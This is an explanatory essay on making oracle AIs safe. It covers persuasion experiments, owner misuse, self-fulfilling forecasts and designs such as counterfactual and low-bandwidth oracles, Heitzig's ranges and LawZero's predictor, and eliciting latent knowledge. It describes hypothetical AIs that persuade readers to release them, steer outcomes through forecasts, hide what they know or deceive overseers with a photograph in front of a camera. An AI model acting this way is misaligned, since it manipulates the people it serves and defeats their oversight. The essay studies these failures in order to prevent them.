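No superintelligent oracle exists, but researchers have measured how well current AI systems persuade people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an unidentified partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading AI model instructed to persuade by giving information. The researchers then subtracted the change in ratings among people who had only chatted with an AI about something non-political.

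| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |

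Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

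Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to Armstrong's proposal to limit answers. To match the debaters, they held the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way). It was still as persuasive as the best human persuaders.

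A yes-or-no limit is much stricter than this one. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a 51-word message, there would be 10^51 possible messages, and picking one would take about 170 yes-or-no answers. The experiment is little evidence of how persuasive an AI could be with 20 such answers, but it does show that an AI can still be persuasive when its replies are shortened to a normal human length.

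The study also found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and whether participants felt that the partner had lied. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Armstrong's random checks would therefore be more useful to an oracle's users than their own sense of whether an answer seems honest.

The participants were paid volunteers who opposed or supported policies, and none of them was guarding anything. The researchers recruited expert persuaders but not people trained to resist persuasion. The AI's effect also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policies, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading would not help a guard who makes one irreversible decision during a conversation. An oracle whose advice takes years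 to carry out would have to keep its readers convinced, though it would also have years of conversations to do it in.

### An oracle serves whoever holds it

The precautions described so far protect people from the oracle but not from its owner. This problem is worse if, as Armstrong argues, an oracle is easy to specify. If people with completely opposed values would all accept the same oracle as safe, they could also all use it for their own purposes.

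Limiting an oracle's answers, even to yes or no, hardly slows a patient owner. At eight answers per character, a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 questions, or about 22 hours at ten seconds each. The owner is also cooperating with the oracle, so he has no reason to enforce the restrictions on himself. To restrain him, other people have to control which questions he can ask.

The help a malicious owner would get from accurate answers depends on what else he needs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models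 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any scientific instruction.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

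The trial is weak evidence that the AI was useless. The researchers designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that even an AI that doubled the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

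A later analysis suggests that part of the failure was due to bad advice. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% for 12 out of 56. The 29 may have been better at laboratory work than the others, so 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make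 several of the same mistakes. An accurate oracle wouldn't make them either, so its owner would face one fewer obstacle than these novices did.

Answers help much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Experts with only the internet worked on four of those sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models' answers.

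An owner who knows some biology would probably get more from an oracle than a novice would. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A government or company rich enough to own a superintelligent oracle could hire such people, along with experienced laboratory staff, so the novice trial probably understates how much the oracle's answers would help them. Even for novices, the risk could grow as models improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

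## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Armstrong's random checks compare an oracle's answers with the facts, which works only if the answers don't alter the facts. Suppose a respected oracle gives a bank a 90% chance of failing this month. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Anyone who checks the forecast later will find that the oracle was right. This is a self-fulfilling forecast, one that comes true because people read it and react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also defines the self-defeating forecast, which makes itself wrong. A forecast of a traffic jam defeats itself if enough drivers respond by taking another road.

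LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and tries to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. An oracle that can only send text may also be able to make its forecasts come true, by influencing what its readers do.

### Why accuracy can reward influence

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also read the answer, which affects the startup's funding and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance of success becomes the announced figure, but 80% is unstable. If the oracle kept revising its forecast to match people's reactions, a forecast that started just below 80% would fall to 10%, and one that started just above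 would climb to 90%.

So the oracle has three accurate answers, and the founder's question doesn't specify which one to give. Its choice will largely determine whether she fails. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to choose answers that lead to outcomes that suit it. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers.

Scoring the oracle on accuracy doesn't settle the choice, and it can make matters worse. Suppose developers count success as 1 and failure as 0, penalise the oracle by the square of the gap between its forecast and the result, and train it on results that arrive after people have read the forecast. The average penalty for an accurate forecast of 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. It is also 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.9, but 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.25 for 0.5. The penalty falls as the result becomes more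 certain, so this training rewards the oracle for making people or events more predictable.

An oracle can even receive a lower penalty for a false forecast than for an accurate one. Heitzig gives a formula for how the startup's chances respond to the published number. Under that formula, announcing 0% leaves a real chance of 5%. This false forecast has an average penalty of 0.05, lower than the 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10%. Announcing 100% produces a real chance of 95% and also has an average penalty of 0.05. Training on this penalty would favour an oracle that gave founders forecasts of either certain failure or certain success.

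This calculation shows that an incentive exists, but a real oracle might never find it. Most forecasts barely affect what they predict, and a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain at all. The incentive also disappears if training doesn't depend on the effects of published answers. But a predictor that ignores its own influence will be wrong wherever that influence is large. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as a difficulty for any good predictor, which either makes systematic errors or may gain by choosing answers that make themselves true.

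### An oracle scored only on answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to stop an oracle from manipulating its readers. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and could write at least one thing that would lead somebody to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle handles each question as follows.

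1. People ask about something measurable, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes an answer, *o*, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure, E, has a small probability.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is off before anyone reads the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system keeps a copy, waits three months, looks up the price from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

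The reward is R = I_E × S(F, *o*), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster scores highest on average by reporting the true average. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − *o*)². If the price will be 40 or 60 with equal probability, an answer of 50 loses 100 points either way. An answer of 60 loses nothing half the time and 400 points the other half, or 200 on average.

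The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so the rewarded answers cannot affect the price. Its best policy is to report the average price to expect if nobody reads the forecast. A plea for release, however persuasive, earns nothing, because people see it only after the oracle's episode has ended. Even if only one answer in 100 is erased, this policy remains best, because the expected reward for every possible answer shrinks by the same factor.

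The oracle learns more slowly, since it gets feedback on only one answer in 100, and the operators never see that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them against putting the same question to a second oracle, though operators facing an emergency would be tempted to. The first oracle might anticipate the second question, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

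This design does not limit the length of an answer, and the operators can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores. But an automated system must be able to score each answer without anybody reading it, which rules out questions like "What should we be worried about?" Asking whether a medical treatment will work gives useful information only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens.

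Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a company's forecast, it earned 70% of the profit it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but never disappeared on the ones people read.

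More training would not help, because the network had already learned to predict unread profit correctly. A forecast equal to a company's unread profit is too low by 30% of that profit once published. To be accurate once published, the forecast for the company above would have to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids steering the company, but its forecast is too low by 1.8 once people use it.

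The argument also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automated scorer and that its only goal is the reward for the current question. The second assumption comes from treating the oracle as a maximiser of that reward, but an oracle that had picked up some other goal in training could still write the persuasive plea.

### An oracle that picks from a fixed list

With a low-bandwidth oracle, by contrast, people read every answer and the oracle is rewarded according to what happens next, but it can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. People would find that length hard to estimate for a machine much cleverer than they are.

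Suppose the oracle must choose, from a list of ten companies, the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is R(*o*) = (10 − *r*) / 9, where *r* is the chosen company's position in the final ranking. The best performer earns 1, the fifth earns 5/9, or about 0.56, and the worst earns 0. Each reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise the oracle could earn more reward by giving a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

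The list prevents the oracle from sending a dangerous message, but not from giving self-fulfilling answers. For example, company A's shares might be set to rise by 6% if the oracle said nothing and company B's by 5%, with investors adding 3 percentage points to whichever company it names. If it names A, then A rises by 9% and B by 5%. If it names B, then B rises by 8% and A by 6%. Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle's choice determines which company rises more. If B's shares would have risen by only 2%, naming B would lift them to 5%, still short of A's 6%, so only naming A would earn the full reward.

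Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if its best answer is the same as it would be if the oracle stayed silent. The design suits these questions, as well as questions whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them. But the operators have to know roughly how strongly people will react before they can tell whether a question is suitable.

This oracle can answer some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't, including ones whose answers people can judge only by experience. For example, if operators want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the one the oracle names and another chosen at random from the list. They then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, and their judgement can be entirely subjective. However, this also rewards the oracle for choosing projects that impress the judges, which may not be the most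 valuable ones.

Combining several oracles is risky when their answers can only be checked together. Suppose one of a cable's 1,024 sections is faulty. Identifying it takes ten yes-or-no answers, but the operators trust messages of no more than five. They can ask one oracle which group of 32 sections contains the fault, test that group, reward the oracle and shut it down, and then ask another oracle which section in the group is faulty. This is safe because they check each half of the answer separately. If they could check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the escape that followed. The chemist who searched a million compounds with 20 answers has this problem, because she can't check that the best compound is in the first half of her list without testing it against the rest.

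### A range chosen by rule

Heitzig thinks a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody will read it, while the person asking knows that they will. The objection is strong for the founder, who needs to know her chances once investors have seen the forecast. It has no force for questions such as tomorrow's rainfall, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Sometimes the counterfactual answer is also the useful one. A health official deciding whether to act on an epidemic may well want to know how many people will fall ill if nobody is warned.

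His remedy is to let the oracle influence people but take away its choice of forecast. The oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. If the rule only required the real chance to fall inside the published set, the founder's oracle could report just 10% or just 90%, since both pass, and would still have a choice. It could also always pass by reporting everything from 0% to 100%.

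Heitzig therefore also requires the published set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers took any part of it as their answer or ignored it. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest one exists. If readers' reactions do not affect the probability, the set contains only that probability.

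For practical use he restricts the answer to an unbroken range. This loosens the condition slightly, because the range includes every value between its ends. Take a theatre that is raising money to reopen. If the oracle declines to answer, the appeal has a 20% chance of reaching its target. If the oracle publishes a probability *p*, donors respond, and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The calculation starts from the baseline and repeatedly asks what would happen if the oracle announced the latest figure:

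- 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3
- 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35
- 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.375
- 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.3875

The figures converge to 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The oracle reports "between 20% and 40%", the range from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast.

Heitzig proves that this method works under three conditions. The reaction must change without jumps, it must never fall as the forecast rises, and a range must not provoke a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. The line 0.2 + 0.5*p* meets the first two. Whether the third holds depends on how donors react to a range. If they respond to the midpoint, a report of 20% to 40% has the same effect as a report of 30%, and the real chance becomes 35%. The condition then holds, because 35% lies between 30% and 40%, the chances that would follow from announcing 20% and 40%. If vague forecasts put donors off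 and the chance fell to 15%, the condition would fail and the published range would be wrong.

The example also shows a drawback of the range. If donors act on any number in it, the chance is at least 30%. The range extends lower only because the rule counts ignoring the answer as one way to use it. And 40% is the only single forecast that would remain true once published, so the oracle had no choice between such forecasts for the range to remove. It could report 40%, provided that nobody scored it on the result. Under the squared penalty, the average penalty for announcing *p* is 0.2 + 0.1*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0, so scoring would favor announcing 0 instead.

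The set is better justified in the founder's case, where there is a real choice, but the result is less tidy. In Heitzig's worked version, the baseline is 40% and ranges unsettle the founder, which breaks the third condition. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, plus a few isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline is below the 80% threshold. Heitzig also offers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which treats the possibilities equally, but the resulting range of 10% to 90% gives her very little information.

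The system has no choice under either rule, but its designers have to choose between the rules, and Heitzig accepts that this is a real decision. The smallest-set rule is also very sensitive to the baseline near the threshold. If the founder's reactions met all three conditions, a baseline of 79% would give a range from 10% to 79%, and a baseline of 81% would give a range from 81% to 90%. A small error in estimating how people react to silence could turn a warning into encouragement.

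### Treating a published forecast as an intervention

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* keeps the single forecast and separates predicting from publishing. The predictor answers the question "What is the chance of this event if somebody publishes the forecast *q*?" for different values of *q*. It treats publication as an intervention, meaning an event imposed from outside that gives no evidence about its causes. If depositors see an expert forecast that their bank has a 90% chance of failing, they may reasonably infer that the expert has found bad loans. If an official picks the number 90% at random and publishes it, the number is no evidence about the loans, though depositors may still panic. The predictor therefore changes its estimates of what depositors will do without changing its estimates of the loans.

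The results of publishing a forecast also never enter the training run that produced it, though developers may add them to the data for a later system. This removes the reward for influence that the squared penalty created. The method requires good estimates for forecasts that nobody publishes, and these estimates are hard to test. They resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature forecasts for different levels of pollution, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses as an example of conditional forecasts. Only one level of pollution will occur, so we can test only one of the forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem, and Heitzig's method also needs accurate answers to them.

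Under *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the scaffold code around the predictor chooses what to publish by looking for a forecast *q* that the predictor would still give if *q* were published. For the theatre, the only such value is 40%. We can compare the designs on the theatre's fundraising appeal if we assume that donors react to an erased answer as they would to silence.

| Design | What it publishes | Real chance once donors have read it |
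|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 30% |
| Low-bandwidth oracle choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, scored by squared error | 0% | 20% |
| Heitzig's range | 20% to 40% | 35%, if donors respond to the midpoint |
| Intervention, with code that looks for a consistent forecast | 40% | 40% |

The low-bandwidth oracle does badly because the question is unsuitable for it. Of the listed answers, 20% would score best if the oracle stayed silent, but 0% scores best once donors react. Armstrong and O'Rourke would advise against asking it this question. The intervention method does best, but it needs an accurate account of how donors respond to every possible forecast, which the formula supplies here.

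There may be no forecast that stays accurate once it is published. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a jam if the published forecast is 50% or lower, because everybody drives, and a 10% chance if the forecast is higher, because people stay away. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The scaffold would publish the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50% here, and an honest system would have to warn readers about the error. Heitzig's method always gives an answer, but in this case the answer would be a range from 10% to 90%.

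There may also be many consistent forecasts, and then checking accuracy gives no protection. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Publishing any probability from 25% to 75% for an upward move makes that the real probability. A forecaster with a target could announce 75% whenever the number was below the target and 25% whenever it was above. The number would move towards the target by an average of 0.5 per step, so it would cover a distance of 50 in about 100 steps, and every forecast would be correct.

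LawZero relies on training to make such a forecaster unlikely, since the predictor is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. The scaffold chooses among consistent forecasts and must follow written criteria that auditors can inspect. One permitted criterion is lowest predicted harm. If the designers counted bankruptcy as a harm, this would favour telling the founder 90%. The scaffold would then be steering her startup towards success, so the system as a whole would have a goal again. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Heitzig offers his rule for this step but notes that it produces a set, while the scaffold publishes a single output.

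Each of these designs tries to stop the oracle from pursuing its own goals through what it tells people. None of them restrains the owner, and the intervention method may give the owner more power. Somebody who wanted the startup to fail could ask what would happen under each possible forecast, learn that publishing a 10% chance of success would make failure 90% likely, and arrange for investors to see that forecast. A counterfactual oracle would be much less useful for this, since it learns only from forecasts that nobody reads.

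## Dangers that nobody thinks to ask about

Every design described so far needs a person to ask it something. The history of refrigerators shows how things can go wrong even when the questions are sensible and the answers true. In the 1920s, refrigerators ran on gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. To show the American Chemical Society that one of them was neither toxic nor flammable, the engineer Thomas Midgley inhaled it without harm and put out a candle with his breath.

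If the companies had owned a perfect oracle, they would surely have asked it whether the new gas was poisonous and whether it would burn. The oracle would have truthfully answered no to both, and CFCs would have gone on sale just as they did. The companies had not asked what the gas would do high in the atmosphere. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the answer in 1974. CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At that height, ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off the gas. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then passes that atom on and can do the same again, many thousands of times.

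An honest oracle can fail to warn people of a danger for three reasons. Perhaps nobody asks about it. Somebody may ask, but word the question so that a true answer leaves the danger out. Or the evidence may contain no sign of the danger, so even a perfect reasoner would not expect it.

In 1930, the companies developing CFCs could have asked whether the gas would harm the ozone layer, which physicists already knew about, but the evidence needed for an answer may not have existed. Most of that evidence existed by 1973. James Lovelock and his colleagues had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, though they reported that the gas posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. By then, an oracle could have identified the danger if someone had asked it Rowland's question.

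### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example of a true answer that leaves out the harm. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, an imaginary building with a camera and so many doors, alarms and machines that he can't operate them well himself. Software operates them for him in three steps.

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
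2. Another model, which has learned from people's ratings, scores how good the forecast video looks.
3. A search program tries many sequences and carries out the one with the highest score.

Some sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so he relies on the forecast video. One sequence might trap a robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, and both accurately forecast what the camera will show, which is in effect all the owner asked for. Extra cameras make such deception harder, but the search will still favour any sequence that fools all of them.

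The predictor can forecast the second video correctly only if its calculations account for the photograph. Christiano and colleagues call information that a model uses but does not report latent knowledge. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", he could reject the sequence without understanding the trick.

To get that answer, developers could train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They can't supply correct answers for videos that fool them, so they must train it on easy cases and hope its answers stay truthful on hard ones. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people label 10,000 easy videos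 without a mistake, both reporters match every label. They differ on the photograph, where the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people mislabel ten of the easy videos, the simulator still matches all 10,000 labels but the translator matches only 9,990, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues try several ways of separating the two and look for a case where each one fails. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool his colleagues, and then label the videos himself. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, he might exploit number 9 while his colleagues think of checking only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the colleagues would then make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all 100 would not, yet it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

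AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict something, such as how proteins fold, may take far less compute than training one that can also explain it to a biologist. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might only record what occupies each point in space, with no entry for "diamond".

These are deliberately worst cases. Christiano and his co-authors reject a method if they can describe any possible model, however unlikely, that would defeat it, so their results do not show that a typical reporter would simulate people. They thought it plausible that a reporter would most naturally learn to translate honestly. They also hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

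Experiments since then have tested easier versions of the problem. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the fact, which was a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used existing Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which have correct information about sensitive topics but learned in training to conceal it. The three techniques that worked best were writing the opening words of a model's answer and letting it continue, putting sample questions and answers before the real question, and training the model further to be honest. The best techniques also worked on leading open models. A language model that simply classified the answers spotted lies almost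 as well as the researchers thought possible.

These results are encouraging for questions that someone has already thought to ask. The researchers knew the facts Qwen3 was concealing, so they could tell when a technique had worked. An auditor looking for a secret word also knows there is a secret to find, whereas the diamond's owner has no reason to suspect one.

LawZero's design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, addresses the problem through the data. The predictor treats a claim about the world and a record of somebody making that claim as different statements. For the SmartVault, it might give a 99% chance that the camera will show the diamond, a 98% chance that a guard watching the video will say the diamond is there, and a 3% chance that it is there. A human simulator asked whether the diamond is there would answer with the guard's 98%. The training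 is meant to penalize this confusion, because the probabilities of related statements have to be consistent. LawZero's researchers accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain information that it never puts into words.

Another approach doesn't depend on anyone wording the question well. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 work, also starts from a vault whose cameras somebody may fool, and proposes looking for anomalies in how the model reaches its forecast. Normally, the forecast shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If the forecast depends on something else, the system should raise an alarm, even if nobody has thought of using photographs to fool the cameras. But a harmless change, such as a new camera, could also look like an anomaly.

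### Harms that people have no word for

Even an honest reporter would be limited by its users' concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI's forecasts rely on viruses. They don't expect an honest reporter to explain viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because the cases are linked by a real infection that the overseers would call miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should answer that miasma was not the cause. The overseers could get good answers for years without learning that viruses exist.

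Not knowing how a harm would happen matters less than it seems to, because questions about outcomes can catch harms whose causes nobody has imagined. Ajeya Cotra explained this in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the LessWrong post that announced the work. A robber may use technology that nobody understands, but people can still understand that the diamond has gone. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about chlorine could have asked whether CFCs would give more people skin cancer by 1990.

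Tool and oracle AIs can't catch an outcome that nobody would recognise as harm. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a slight change in the air that drives people mad so slowly that an observer never sees anything clearly wrong. They think an AI could prevent this without understanding the process, by following a cautious rule such as keeping people in the conditions to which they are adapted wherever possible. That rule would have flagged CFCs, because filling the air with a long-lasting gas that does not occur in nature changes everybody's conditions. It would also have delayed many harmless products.

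### When the evidence gives no sign

LawZero trains its predictor to approach the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a reasoner should hold after combining its starting beliefs with the data. The posterior can still be wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presents a theorem about predictors that deviate from the posterior, but leaves open whether the posterior itself accounts for the hazards that matter, which depends on whether the data contain enough information about them.

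Suppose a reasoner in 1930 gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to the theory that CFCs will damage the ozone layer. Tests for poison come out clean whether or not the theory is true, so after a million clean tests the chance is still 1 in 1,000. A faster computer would not help either, because only new evidence that bears on the theory can reveal the danger. Then somebody takes a measurement in the upper atmosphere, and the result is 50 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. This raises the odds from 1:999 to 50:999, a chance of about 4.8%.

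The later history of CFCs suggests this problem is serious. After 1974, scientists asked the right question, but their models predicted a gradual loss of ozone. In 1985, British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over their Antarctic station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds. The best human forecasters did not predict the thinning, though a perfect reasoner might have done so from the evidence available in 1974.

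### "Would we regret this?"

People who can't think of a particular danger can still ask a general question, such as whether they will regret releasing a gas. If the answer is yes, they can narrow down the reason by asking whether the regret concerns health, then whether it concerns the air, and so on, much as the chemist did with her list of compounds.

To answer, the oracle needs a model of what people value, including how they weigh one harm against another. CFCs replaced gases that poisoned people, so a company might regret selling them but regret not selling them even more. Christiano and colleagues think that judging how good an action's consequences would be is well beyond what their honest reporter could do. Judging the distant future may require ideas that nobody has yet.

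One proposal for catching such dangers is to have the AI forecast people's judgements. A person compares possible versions of himself 24 hours from now and picks the one he would most trust to make decisions. He might prefer a version who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on until somebody in the chain understands the long-term effects. The AI chooses its action according to what it predicts this last person would think. For CFCs, the chain would need to reach only the 1980s, when many people regretted using them.

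The method has trouble with harms that change the person judging them. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a man watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose for its long-term effect on him. Five years later, he decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and he has no regrets. They would compare him with the versions of himself who saw other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think this a bad outcome. But if most mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, the comparison would give the wrong result, because the sane version would be the exception. They would therefore give extra weight to the conditions most like those in which humans have lived. This correction is sensible, but someone has to think of it and add it.

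A simpler option is to describe the harm vaguely. LawZero's design requires people to choose the harmful event, but they can describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor is supposed to keep several readings open if the wording is unclear. Suppose people ask whether a gas will "seriously harm many people", and the predictor gives equal weight to two readings. The chance is 0.1% if "harm" means poisoning and 40% if it includes injury from sunlight, so the answer is about 20%, which would surprise anybody who had thought only of poisoning. The vague question catches a harm that a precise question would miss, though it will also raise alarms about things that people don't mind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure might already amount to solving the alignment problem.

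Asking an oracle AI what people would regret can reveal dangers that nobody has named, but only if the evidence points to them and people would eventually object to them.

### "What should we ask?"

People could also ask the oracle which questions they have overlooked. To answer, it would need a way to rank thousands of possible questions by relevance, and Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Karnofsky that the word "relevance" hides most of the difficulty.

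One way to rank questions is by how much each answer would improve a decision. Suppose a committee values a harmless release of a gas at +10, a release that damages the ozone layer at −500, and no release at 0. It plans to release the gas because it assumes the gas is safe. The predictor gives a 40% chance of ozone damage and a 0.01% chance of fire. Learning the fire risk would not change the plan, so that question is worth 0. Given the ozone risk, releasing the gas has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 500 = −194, so the committee would cancel the release. The ozone question is therefore worth 194 and ranks first.

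If the predictor has evidence of the danger, this ranking turns up the question that the companies failed to ask in 1930. It also depends on the committee's values, which may be incomplete. If the committee's list of bad outcomes contains only fire and poisoning, the ozone question scores zero.

The calculation also requires forecasting how the committee will react to each answer. If ordinary code makes the forecast from numbers the committee wrote down, an auditor can check every step. If developers instead train a network to suggest questions that lead to better decisions, they are rewarding it for its effect on people, and it may learn to influence them in other ways.

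### Warnings that nobody requested

A system that reported dangers without being asked would be more convenient, but it would have to decide what to mention. Suppose it can produce 1,000 true statements about refrigerants, and the staff have time to read three a day. There are about 166 million possible sets of three, so each day's choice gives the system as much influence as about 27 yes-or-no answers. The chemist needed 20 to pick one compound from a million. Armstrong's random checks would find nothing wrong, because every statement is true. But the system could report every death from a leak of sulphur dioxide and never mention that CFCs stay in the air for decades.

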